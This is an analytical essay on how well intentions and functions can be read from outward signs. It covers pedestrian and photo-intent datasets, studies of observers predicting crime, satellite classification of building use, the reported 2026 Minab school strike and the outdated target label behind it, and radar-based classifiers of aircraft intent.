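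*TrajFusionNet* (2025) and its successor *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) both describe their task as predicting crossing intention, and both use PIE and JAAD. The newer paper also trains models on the two datasets combined, which requires a label they share. Viewers rated intention only for PIE, so the shared label must be whether the pedestrian crosses. *Seeing Beyond Frames* (2025) gives raw video to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that handles both images and text, without training it on the task, and reports better results on JAAD than existing methods. Since JAAD has no intention ratings, these results can only measure how well the model predicts actions, even if its written reasoning mentions what a pedestrian wants.

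The choice of label changes what counts as a good score. The complete version of JAAD, which *TrajFusionNet+* uses, includes roughly 2,800 people, about 2,100 of whom are away from the road and not crossing. A program that always answers "won't cross" is therefore right for at least three-quarters of the people in the dataset. On PIE's rated intention, the best constant answer is "yes".

Two other papers describe attempts to get closer to the pedestrian's state of mind. For the 2024 paper, five professional annotators added reasons for the behavior of all 1,842 PIE pedestrians, such as "pedestrian giving right-of-way to ego-car" (the car with the camera). These reasons explain why a person who may want to cross is standing still, which an outcome label doesn't do. But the annotators still had only the video, so the reasons are further guesses. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from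 Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) notes that most methods infer what pedestrians are about to do from outward cues, and instead uses video from the pedestrian's own viewpoint. Such video may show what has caught the pedestrian's attention, but an approaching car wouldn't normally have access to it.

### Motives read into photographs

Pedestrian datasets record what the person did next, but *Intentonomy* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2021) has no such record. The team wanted software to recognise why people post pictures on social media, and collected 14,455 photographs from Unsplash, a site that offers pictures for free reuse. Their 28 labels, which include "in love", "harmony" and "enjoy life", come from a psychologists' list of 161 human motives. The team dropped motives that a single picture can't reveal, such as wanting to be on time, so the dataset favours visible ones.

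Choosing from a list of 28 motives is slow and requires expertise, so the team gave Mechanical Turk workers a simpler job. Each worker saw a reference picture beside a grid of others and picked out those that clearly had a different intent. For the 1,715 pictures used for tuning and testing, the team treated a single expert's opinion as the gold standard, which makes the labels more consistent but leaves no disagreement to measure. The team is careful to call the labels "perceived intent", since nobody asked the photographers what they intended. Even if someone had, people who upload pictures for strangers to reuse may have quite different motives from people who post them for friends.

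To find out which parts of a picture help identify its motive, the team drew boxes around the objects and removed either the objects or their surroundings. In other versions, they blurred one of the two, replaced it with a texture, or cut it into tiles and shuffled them. They retrained the classifier on each version and compared the scores. For most motives, removing either part made recognition worse. Objects alone worked about as well as the full picture for "attractive" and "in love", while surroundings worked well for "natural beauty" and the appreciation of architecture. Motives such as "easy life" and "social life" were linked to few or no objects or surroundings, and for some motives the classifier did about as well as random guessing.

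The motives the classifier recognised well are often close to classes defined by appearance. A picture labelled "natural beauty" is usually a landscape, and a program can learn to recognise landscapes without information about why people photograph them.

### Street fights before the first punch

Street camera footage can show whether a fight broke out, so it can be used to check people's predictions of violence. *What happens next?* (Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues, 2004) tested such predictions with 100 scenes from British urban cameras. Of these, 18 led to fights or vandalism, another 18 resembled them as closely as possible but led to no crime, and the remaining 64 showed various ordinary situations. Fifty professional observers and fifty untrained ones watched 15 seconds of each scene, ending before any incident. The last frame stayed on screen for five more seconds while they rated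 the likelihood of trouble on a six-point scale.

*Predicting criminal incidents on the basis of non-verbal behaviour*, by Crundall and Eyre-Jackson, reports that camera operators were right 69.5 per cent of the time and students 72 per cent on the crime scenes and their matches. Guessing would give 50 per cent. *Telling friend from foe*, a bachelor's thesis by Schenk (2018), puts the accuracy at almost 90 per cent when the crime scenes are compared with the ordinary scenes. Telling a tense group from a few shoppers is much easier than telling which of two tense groups will fight, and only the harder comparison is a fair test of seeing intent.

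Observers relied mainly on gestures and body position. Professionals were no better than students at telling the scenes apart, though they were more inclined to predict a crime. Most of the professionals were men, and a follow-up experiment did not settle whether women do better at the task, so a sex difference may have hidden some benefit of experience.

Accuracy of 70 per cent is well above chance but wouldn't be enough for automatic alarms. If one tense scene in 100 ends in a fight, and observers are right 70 per cent of the time whether or not a fight follows, they would raise about 42 false alarms for every fight they correctly predicted.

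Crundall and Eyre-Jackson suspected that freezing the last frame gave novices time to find clues that an expert would catch at once. They showed 30 police officers and 30 members of the public ten clips that led to crimes in Nottingham and ten that did not. The screen went black at the end for half the viewers. In that condition, the police seemed somewhat better at telling the clips apart, but the evidence was marginal (p = 0.078). There was clearer evidence that police officers predicted crimes more often than the public did, including when none followed.

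A review by Adiarte, Carbon and colleagues (2025), *The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment*, counts this as the only one of four studies in which police significantly outperformed lay people. The percentages the review gives, 55.7 for police and 49.6 for lay people, measure how often each group correctly named the type of crime from four options after clips that did lead to one, not whether they could tell that a crime was coming. In 2011, Grant and Williams found no reliable advantage for operators when 12 of them classified 55.5 per cent of clips correctly and 12 untrained people classified 46.5 per cent correctly.

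*Patterns of saliency and semantic features distinguish gaze of expert and novice* (Peng, Burling and colleagues, 2024) used harder comparisons, including playful scenes and confrontations that didn't end in violence. An earlier analysis of the same experiment had found that operators predicted fights better than novices. Peng's team tracked the eyes of eleven operators and ten novices and found that the operators were more alike in what they looked at than the novices were. This may explain the operators' advantage, but viewers who shared a bad habit would also look at the same things.

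How much these experiments test judgements of intention depends on where each clip stops. One Nottingham clip ends with a man's arm drawn back to throw a punch. By then the attack has started, and a viewer only has to recognise it. The clips are also labelled by whether a fight followed, which has the same weakness as labelling pedestrians by whether they crossed the road. A clip of a man who means to hit someone but lets his friends pull him away would be labelled harmless. A clip of two men joking who start fighting just after it ends would be labelled a crime, though neither may have wanted a fight at the start.

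### Intentions that shape a movement

Some psychologists argue that certain intentions are visible well before the act. In 2016, Andrea Cavallo, Cristina Becchio and colleagues recorded people reaching for a bottle to pour or drink from it, then showed observers only the reach and the grasp. Observers told the two intentions apart more often than chance, and did better on reaches in which the measurable differences were larger. The reaches differ because people grasp a bottle in a way that makes the next movement easy, so a plan to pour already affects the height of the wrist and the shape of the hand.

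Pretending doesn't always remove such differences. In experiments that Sverker Runeson and Gunilla Frykholm published in 1983, people with reflective patches on their bodies lifted boxes, and observers saw only moving points of light. Some lifters pretended their box was heavier than it was. Observers could often see the pretence and still estimate the real weight, because a body has to balance the load it is actually carrying.

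Pierre Jacob and Marc Jeannerod set out the limits of this view in 2005 with a thought experiment. Dr Jekyll, a surgeon, operates on anaesthetised patients. Mr Hyde, a sadist, makes exactly the same movements with a scalpel on victims who are awake. An observer could not tell the two men apart by watching their hands and would have to look at the patient.

The bottle experiments partly answer this objection by showing that movements that look alike may differ measurably. But pouring and drinking require different next movements, whereas Jekyll and Hyde are about to make the same cut. As with trawling, movement reveals a plan only if the plan already requires moving differently. A man about to throw a punch has to get within reach and shift his weight, but a driver carrying a bomb can steer and brake exactly as if he were carrying a parcel.

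### People who hide their aims

Bag thieves try to look like everyone else. *'Who's the Thief?'* (Koller, Wetter and Hofer, 2015) tested whether viewers could pick them out in video of the build-up to real thefts at an international airport. According to *Trained police can spot bag thieves before they commit a crime* (Fradera, 2016), each of the 12 recordings contained one to three thieves among 20 to 100 innocent people. The 315 participants watched each recording in three phases and could name up to three suspects after each phase. In the first phase, only police officers and detectives did better than chance. Students accused too few people, and police recruits accused too many innocent ones.

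This is the best evidence that trained people can see a concealed hostile aim. The thefts were real, and the recordings showed who was guilty. Fradera reports the researchers' suggestion that plotters are tense and have to try to look normal, unlike other travellers. Another possible explanation is that the observers recognised the steps of a theft. A thief has to find a bag, watch its owner and get close, and a passenger waiting for a flight doesn't. That would fit with criminal investigators, who know how thieves work, doing best. Every recording also contained a thief, whereas most hours of airport footage would not.

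Nervousness on its own seems to be a poor clue. *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior* describes an experiment in which observers who looked for signs of nerves correctly told smugglers from non-smugglers only 39.2 per cent of the time, significantly worse than guessing. The smugglers had seemed less nervous than the non-smugglers.

Guards might judge intent better by provoking a reaction. In the original *Telling friend from foe*, Wijn, Kleij and colleagues (2017) had volunteers, some with hostile instructions, carry a bag past a checkpoint. On the way, some got attention from a security officer or heard noise like a police radio. The idea is that only people with something to hide will think these cues are about them. Observers who later watched recordings identified intent more accurately when the volunteer had both a strong cue and a demanding mental task,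 such as counting steps. Schenk showed video from the study to 12 police officers and 15 students and found no effect of either the cue or the task. This replication was too small to rule out a modest effect, but it doesn't support the original finding.

Studies of concealed weapons have firmer ground truth because the researchers hand out the objects themselves. Adiarte and colleagues describe three experiments in which Dawn Sweet's team used staged video. Police and students were slightly better than chance at detecting a hidden handgun and at judging whether one of several people had an unstable device in a backpack. When they had to choose which of two people was carrying the device, they were right exactly half the time. In *Police Officers’ (In)ability to Detect Concealed Objects*, Quigley-McBride concludes that there is no evidence that anyone can detect concealment by watching from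 a distance, and urges American courts to reconsider how they assess the behaviour that officers cite to justify stopping people. "No evidence" is a little too strong given the first two results, but her practical point still holds, because such a small advantage over guessing would seldom justify searching anyone.

The United States Transportation Security Administration ran a large behaviour detection programme at airports, training officers to look for passengers whose behaviour was unusual for an airport. *Why Behavioral Indicators May Fail to Reveal Mental States* concludes that the programme seems to have failed after spending close to a billion dollars, though the agency appears to disagree. In its first three years, the programme led to 232,000 inspections, and the police arrested none of those passengers for posing a threat to security, according to a 2010 report that Schenk cites.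 This isn't surprising, because attackers are so rare. The count also can't show whether officers missed an attacker, because they had no later outcome to record for the people they let through.

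## Buildings classified by use, and the strike on the school in Minab

A building's use is usually easier to verify than a traveller's intentions, because it lasts for years and anyone who lives nearby can say what it is. It is harder to verify from a satellite, because a school and an office block may both have a flat roof and a yard, and the sign over the door can't be read from above.

*Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017) introduced a dataset to test how well software can infer a site's use from satellite images. It holds 1,047,691 images covering 207 countries and territories. Each image has at least one box around a site, and each box is labelled with one of 62 categories, such as "hospital", "solar farm" and "military facility", or as "false detection" if it contains none of them. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded the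 project.

### Labels from maps, checked against pictures

The team considered copying its labels from OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit. But many of its entries are wrong, inconsistent or missing, and it may give only a building's current label, which may not apply to older satellite pictures. If the team had instead asked crowd workers to label pictures from scratch, the workers would often have had to guess, because people rarely see buildings from above.

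The team used maps to propose labels and people to check them. It took candidate locations from several volunteer-made datasets, removed duplicates and close neighbours, and limited categories that clustered in a few regions. Workers on GeoHIVE, a crowdsourcing site owned by the satellite company DigitalGlobe, then saw a picture with the location circled and a category named. They marked the category as present, absent or hidden by clouds. A smaller, more experienced group drew boxes around the confirmed sites, and other trusted workers graded the boxes. In all, 642 people spent about 2,800 hours on this.

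For a class like "school", most of the information about use therefore came from the map, and ultimately from somebody who knew the place. The crowd could only reject labels that the picture seemed to contradict. This removes some mistakes, but also correctly labeled examples that don't look typical of their class. The maps listed 1,938 suitable wind farm locations in the United States, yet the finished dataset has few American wind farms because the crowd rejected many of them. The team thinks the thin towers were hard to see from directly overhead. The crowd could also reject a school that looks like an office block, so scores on this dataset probably overstate the software's accuracy.

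The labels also don't record most changes over time, because each site keeps one label even though its first and last pictures are about 3.8 years apart on average. The team acknowledges that some pictures labelled "construction site" may not show one. It also notes that people can repurpose a building, which makes its use still harder to see.

### Uses that show from above

Christie and colleagues tested several neural networks on sites that the networks had not seen in training. One used only the pictures and added up its scores over every picture of a site. The most elaborate took in the pictures in order, together with metadata such as the date, the rough location, the angle of the sun and the size of the box. Another got the metadata and no pictures at all, which gives some idea of how far a program can get by exploiting regularities in the dataset. These are their F1 scores for ten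 categories:

| Category | Metadata only | Pictures only | Pictures in order, with metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll booth | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Solar farm | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Storage tank | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Place of worship | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Military facility | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Educational institution | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Hospital | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Police station | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
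| Office building | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Shipyard | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The categories with high scores are defined by function, but their function largely determines how they look. A solar farm has to spread its panels in the sun, and a toll booth has to stand across a road. A police station, however, needs rooms with desks, which can go under nearly any roof. The shipyard's low score is surprising because docks and slipways should be visible, and it shows that a distinctive use doesn't guarantee a high score.

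For military facilities, pictures alone gave a score of 0.51, not far above the 0.43 for a program that used no pictures. Military bases tend to be large, so the program could probably identify many of them from the size of the box. Box size is little help in classifying a single building at the edge of a base. The team also gave the networks a margin of ground around each box, and for a school next to a naval base the margin would include part of the base.

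The picture-only network's average score rose from 0.62 when it judged single images to 0.68 when its scores were added up over all images of a site. The team hoped that software might eventually use dates and times to recognise patterns of life, for example telling offices from blocks of flats by whether the car park fills during working hours. But about a fifth of the sites had only one picture, and taking the pictures in order was hardly better than adding up the scores.

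*Earth AI* (Bell, Aides and colleagues, 2025) reports 81.70 per cent accuracy for a Google model trained further on this dataset, compared with a previous best of 79.30 per cent. Accuracy is the share of all sites that a model labels correctly, so it isn't comparable with the F1 scores above, and it can rise even if police stations and offices remain as hard to identify as before.

*Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that uses different sites and much coarser pictures. It contains 18,756 satellite images of infrastructure, in which each pixel covers 10 metres of ground. The best model reached an average F1 of 57.9 per cent over ten types of facility. It did well on airports (85.3 per cent) and data centres (77.6 per cent) but much worse on most of the power sector, where scores ranged from 27.5 to 46.2 per cent. Some of this is due to resolution, because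 Christie and colleagues' networks scored about 0.85 on electric substations in sharper pictures, although the newer test also requires models to distinguish two types of substation. *Infra-Bench CLS* leaves out water works because their design varies so much between regions that they have no consistent appearance at 10 metres.

None of the ten types is a school, a hospital or a barracks. The labels treated as correct answers come from OpenStreetMap, and they need checking too. When the team compared 376 power sites in Maine and New Hampshire with official maps, it found that volunteers often confused the two types of substation.

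### What happened in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab. US intelligence had classified the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an Iranian military force whose navy had a base next door.

Much of the public account of the targeting comes from *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry described its findings to Bloomberg on condition of anonymity. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry, so outsiders can't check the officials' accounts of databases, staffing and reviews against the documents. The satellite pictures and the school's web pages are public and don't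 depend on these officials.

Reported death tolls vary. In early April, Minab's prosecutor put the final toll at 156, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The prosecutor counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. In March, Military Times reported at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials.

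In the first days, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died, a figure that Reuters could not confirm (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quotes an Iranian-American journalist, Banafsheh Zand, who objected that all the figures came from the regime. The prosecutor is also an Iranian official, but his count is probably the best available because it is itemised and lower than the 168 to 180 that Iranian officials first claimed.

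### Nine years of visible signs

The school stood less than 100 yards from the naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite pictures, which Military Times cites, found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg reports that walls and separate entrances seem to have been complete by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, rows for school assembly and play markings on the ground.

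The reports disagree about whether pupils moved into an old military building. Bloomberg says the school was built on land that had been part of the compound, while Military Times says it replaced a headquarters. Zand told Fox News that the school was for the children of the Guard's navy. Teaching officers' children would not make a school a military objective. Fox News also reports that the school had been there for more than a decade. If so, lessons may have begun before the wall was finished, and the military label may have been wrong for longer than the pictures suggest.

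Anyone could find the school online. Reuters found that it had its own website and was active on social media. It also appeared in Iranian business listings, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

At least one US intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed. According to the officials, the analyst noted the changes in 2019 in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which targeting staff use. The headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* refers to a note "saying one was a school", but the article itself and the Bloomberg investigation describe only a note about changes. The difference matters because a note about a new wall should prompt another look at the site, while a note identifying it as a school should take it off the target list.

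The Decoder identifies the main database as MIDB, the Modernized Integrated Database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs it and is years late in replacing it with an automated system called MARS. The US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to MIDB, and in the mid-2010s some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. Analysts reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

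The imagery behind the target was seven years old, according to New York Times reporting cited by The Decoder. Its age explains less about the mistake than is usually suggested. If the figure is right, the imagery dated from about 2019, after the walls had gone up and the play markings had become visible in commercial pictures. It therefore probably showed signs of the school, but someone needed to look at it without assuming that the label was correct.

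### The reviews before the strike

The military calls the stages between a database entry and a missile launch the kill chain. Former military leaders interviewed by Albergotti said the compound would have been a deliberate target, meaning one that planners choose in advance. It was probably on a list that US Central Command (Centcom), which runs operations in the Middle East, has compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise.

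In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers would normally look at each target again. If they noticed anything odd, they could ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. It's unclear whether anyone asked for this before the Minab strike. Albergotti writes that without an older image beside the current one, a reviewer with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

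The kill chain has traditionally included intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The Maven Smart System is now used between the intelligence work and the later reviews. This Palantir software combines more than 150 sources of data and is named after Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for recognising objects in drone video. The officials told Bloomberg that staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its uncorrected classification, and that the system listed it among the recommended targets for the first day.

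US targeting doctrine also has an optional step, target vetting, in which analysts check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder reports that it's unclear whether Centcom took this step. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

Specialists in reducing civilian harm didn't review the site either. Their reviews, which include mapping the civilians around a target, had become routine, though they weren't mandatory. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut several teams of these specialists by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's had gone from ten people to one. The officials also blamed a decision not to involve Centcom's team in planning. Bloomberg cautions that nobody knows whether the team's checks would have raised doubts about Minab.

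Confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage, according to The New Indian Express, which summarises Bloomberg's findings. That confidence is much weaker evidence than the number of reviewers suggests. If each of $n$ reviewers misses a wrong label with probability $m$, and they judge independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

$$P(\text{all miss}) = m^n$$

If five reviewers each miss half of all wrong labels, and their errors are independent, together they miss only one in 32. But if all five rely only on the same database entry, they make the same mistake, and five reviews catch no more errors than one. A lawyer can correctly judge whether a Guard base is a lawful target without learning that the site was mislabeled as a Guard base.

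### What has come out since September

In September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran said it had reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this failure went beyond negligence. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

The Pentagon has not published its own findings. The officials told Bloomberg that its inquiry, which began in March, had been nearly complete for several months. But a Pentagon official said in October that it was still under way, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Hegseth's advisers had told staff that the report would not come out before the elections on 3 November, though the exact timing was undecided. Draft defence bills in both houses of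 Congress would require the Pentagon to release the report. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had also delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike. The United States still had not publicly accepted responsibility when Bloomberg published its investigation.

### How a label goes out of date

A label that records a building's use can become wrong without any change to the building. If a school moves into an old barracks during the holidays, the roof looks the same, so even the best image classifier cannot detect the change. An analyst has to wait for visible signs, such as children in the yard, or ask someone on the ground.

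A label can also stay in a database long after the evidence for it has stopped being current. Suppose a fraction $h$ of all the sites in a database change use each year, and nobody checks them. After $t$ years, the chance that a label is still correct is

$$P(\text{still correct}) = (1-h)^t$$

If one site in 1,000 changes use each year, a ten-year-old label has a 99 per cent chance of being right, and a list of 1,000 such labels would contain about ten wrong ones. If one site in 100 changes use each year, about 96 would be wrong. The true rate for military targets isn't public, and it presumably differs between a missile silo and a row of buildings at the edge of a town. In both examples, more than 90 per cent of the labels would be correct, so reviewers would learn to trust the list.

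A database can reduce this problem by storing the date and kind of evidence with each label, so that "naval facility" appears as "naval facility, last confirmed from imagery in 2012". Staff could then treat old evidence as a reason to check the building again. A recent review date isn't enough, because reviewers might only have confirmed that the entry was still in the database.

At Minab, visible signs of the new use existed for years, and one analyst recorded some of them. Much of the failure was therefore a failure to update the building's classification. The hospitals and offices that Christie and colleagues' networks failed to recognise are a different case, because the pictures may not contain enough information for anyone to identify them.

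The outdated label also weakened Additional Protocol I's presumption that a school is not being used for military purposes, which applies only in case of doubt. By the officials' account, the reviewers had little doubt because the database listed the site as military. The separate duty to verify a target, which the UN mission invoked, gives more protection here because it applies even without doubt.

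### Data, speed or missing software

Albergotti's sources blame people rather than AI. In their view, analysts failed to recognise changes in satellite pictures and either missed public information about the school or didn't put it in the database. The chronology supports them, because the label was out of date long before the war began and the error could have arisen without AI. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, also told Military Times that the attack looked like a strike on given coordinates, though he had no inside knowledge. He thought the main problem was how close the school was to the base. According to Bloomberg, however, the school site was itself on the target list, so the missiles hadn't strayed from the base.

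Albergotti goes further and writes that AI would be unlikely to make such an error. That is harder to accept, because Maven processed the site and recommended it as a target. The officials said some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, although it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts can be true. If staff believed the software was checking the data, they had less reason to check it themselves, even if it did everything its contract required.

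Reports also differ on how much the language model inside Maven contributed. The Decoder writes that Claude, a model made by Anthropic, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti describes such models as scanning and summarising documents. Nothing published so far shows that an AI system chose the school on its own. A program that ranks targets by importance would have ranked the entry people gave it, and a Guard naval facility would come near the top.

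The argument that speed was to blame rests on the final days before the strike. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the collapse of negotiations with Iran had left only days to assess and approve them. Staff had once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and Maven reduced much of that work to minutes. Speed helps explain why nobody caught the wrong label in those final days, but it can't explain why the label stayed wrong from 2017 to 2025, when nobody was in a hurry.

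The lack of time was also partly a staffing problem. If a fresh look at one site, including a web search, takes 15 minutes, then 1,000 sites take 250 hours, or about four days for six people working ten-hour shifts. That is a lot to ask of a command preparing for war, but a full civilian-harm team of ten could have done it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected career and said that even in 2017 he could hardly find people to do it.

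Automated checks might have caught the error with less work. Software that compares old and new images could flag a new wall without having to recognise a school, which the scores above suggest it would do unreliably. But armies build often. If a third of 1,000 sites show new construction, reviewers get more than 300 alerts, most of them about garages and fences. Hindsight also makes the images look clearer than they were, since everyone who studies the painted walls now knows they belonged to a school.

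A comparison with public maps and listings would produce fewer, more informative alerts, because few entries on a list of military targets should share their coordinates with a primary school. Christie and colleagues also started from maps instead of asking people to guess uses from overhead images. Coverage is uneven, so an unlisted site may still be a school, and an enemy could register a barracks as a school. But a match would only send the site to a person for review, and years of online posts and photographs are harder to fake than a pin on a map.

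Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. An unnamed person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, but outsiders can't tell how well it works without a count of false alarms and missed errors. Palantir built the function within months of the strike, which suggests that the check was technically feasible.

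## Aircraft classified as hostile from their tracks

At Minab, analysts had years to correct the wrong label. The crew of a warship or fighter that picks up an unknown aircraft may have only a few minutes to decide what it is and what its pilot means to do. They often can't see it and have only a radar track, which records its position, height and speed over time, and perhaps a transponder reply. Engineers have written many programs that assign these tracks labels like "attack", "reconnaissance" or "hostile". The engineers often report accuracies of around 90 per cent, but mostly on simulated aircraft, which have no pilots.

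### From a radar track to "hostile"

*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes a program meant to run on a combat aircraft and classify another aircraft nearby as "hostile", "non-hostile" or "suspicious". The program first estimates the other aircraft's type, then combines that estimate with how it is moving relative to the combat aircraft.

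The eight types include airliners, small drones, fighters and air-to-air missiles. Three classifiers predict the type from one second of track at a time, using height, velocity, acceleration, turn rate and the strength of the radar echo. Each alone is right 74 to 81 per cent of the time.

The program merges the classifiers' answers using Dempster-Shafer theory, which allows belief to be assigned to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. Each classifier first assigns "could be anything" a share of belief equal to its error rate. The program then adjusts for two pairs that look alike on radar: bombers and airliners, and military and civilian helicopters. If a classifier gives 0.40 to "bomber" and 0.35 to "airliner", the program moves 0.70 of the combined 0.75 to "bomber or airliner" because the two values are nearly equal. If the values were 0.70 and 0.05, it would move only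 0.10.

Dempster's original rule for merging evidence discards conflicting evidence and rescales the rest, which can fail badly when sources disagree. In a well-known example by Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99 per cent sure of meningitis and another is 99 per cent sure of concussion, but each allows a 1 per cent chance of a tumour. Merging their opinions under the rule makes the tumour certain. Bhutia and colleagues avoid some of this by assigning conflicting evidence about two look-alike classes to the pair jointly. Because intent can change during a flight, their program discards its earlier estimate of intent when new evidence differs too much from it.

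The intent step uses three rules from fighter-manoeuvre doctrine. The other aircraft is getting closer, its nose points towards the program's own aircraft, and if it is behind, it is flying in roughly the same direction. Together these count as "attacking". The program also assigns each type to a threat level, and the two together determine the label:

| Threat level | Attacking | Not attacking |
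|---|---|---|
| High: fighter, bomber, air-to-air missile | Hostile | Suspicious |
| Middle: military helicopter, small drone, unresolved type | Hostile or suspicious | Non-hostile |
| Low: civilian aircraft | Suspicious | Non-hostile |

The middle level has two labels for attacking aircraft because the published definitions overlap. The team also puts "bomber or airliner" at this level, so an airliner flying towards the combat aircraft can meet the definition of "hostile" just because the program can't rule out a bomber. The team introduced groups like this to avoid dangerous mistakes, but here the uncertainty raises an airliner's threat level.

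The program receives no transponder code or information about nationality, so an allied fighter closing from behind to join the formation would satisfy all three rules and count as hostile. A hijacked airliner deliberately steered at the combat aircraft would count only as "suspicious" if the program identified its type correctly.

Since no public dataset existed, the team generated 500 tracks of 20 seconds for each type. The program identified the type correctly 88 per cent of the time and the intent 93 per cent. The figure for type may be partly due to lenient scoring, because the team's criteria accept "bomber or airliner" as correct for either. A simple decision tree that judged each second separately also scored 93 per cent for intent. Merging its answers over time with Dempster's original rule lowered this to 85 per cent, while merging them with the team's own rule kept it at 93. The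 team argues that its rule makes the correct predictions more confident.

### Where the intent labels come from

The 93 per cent measures agreement with labels that the team calculated from the same three rules, so it does not measure how well the program recognises what a pilot meant to do. The program's input includes the share of each second during which each rule holds. The attacking tracks also came from a search for movements that met limits on the same angles and distances. The tracks, the labels and much of the program's input therefore all depend on the same geometry. To score well, the program had to identify the type and reproduce the label calculation from the quantities used in it.

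In one of the team's demonstrations, the program labels an approaching air-to-air missile "hostile", then relabels it "suspicious" when its path bends away. The missile has no intentions, and whoever fired it presumably still wants to hit something, so the label reflects where the missile is pointing. A pilot would want to know that, but "on an attacking course" would be a more accurate label than "hostile".

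*A GRU-Based Method for Predicting Intention of Aerial Targets* (Teng, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network trained to choose among seven intentions, including attack, feint and retreat. The 10,000 samples came from a combat simulator. A computer labelled them by rule, and experts corrected the ambiguous labels. The network's answers matched the labels 90.5 per cent of the time. Replacing the last reading in each sample with a forecast, so that the network could answer half a second earlier, lowered this to 89.7 per cent. Forecasting two readings lowered it to about 70 per cent.

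The experts' corrections bring in some outside knowledge, but the experts were judging simulated aircraft too. The network also found 85 per cent of the feints, which is suspiciously high given that a pilot makes a feint so that the enemy will mistake it for an attack. The simulated feints were probably easier to recognise than a competent pilot's would be.

In *Air Combat Intention Recognition with Incomplete Information*, Xia, Chen and Fang (2023) argue that a fighter must follow certain patterns of speed, position and radar use to achieve a given purpose. Their argument is weaker than the one for recognising trawlers by their speed, because many patterns in air combat are habits that a pilot can break.

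Xia and colleagues screen out false attacks by calculating how likely the enemy is to continue the attack. Their formula includes the pilot's "combat motivation" and "operational preference", each a number between 0 and 1. Someone has to supply these numbers, yet they describe much the same state of mind the program is supposed to infer. If data on whether an enemy radar was on or off is missing and the surrounding readings don't settle it, the program fills in the more dangerous state.

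The objection about circular labels applies fully to the work of Bhutia and colleagues and largely to that of Teng and colleagues. It applies to the work of Xia and colleagues to the extent that their simulated enemy follows the rules used to recognise it. The same is true of *Information Entropy-Based Intention Prediction of Aerial Targets under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which also takes its rules from prior knowledge of air combat.

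It applies less to *AeroIntent* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which uses 990 simulated drone flights. The team wrote 22 flight programs for five missions: transit, reconnaissance, probe, strike and escape. Each flight is labelled with the objective of the program that flew it. Every mission used the same range of aircraft and payloads, so carrying a bomb doesn't reveal the mission. The team tested its model only on flight programs that weren't used in training.

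Under these conditions, the team's model, which combines radar with a camera image, was right 71.6 per cent of the time. It recognised 94 per cent of strikes but only 24 per cent of probes, in which a drone approaches and then turns back. The best model that used only the track recognised 3 per cent of probes. A probe and a strike may look the same until the drone turns, and by then a defender may already have fired.

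The labels still come from the team's own idea of each mission. The model's instructions describe a strike as a committed approach to the target, and the team wrote the strike programs to fly that way. Each test used only five flight programs, each repeated in 45 combinations of scenery and equipment, so its 225 flights covered only five ways of flying.

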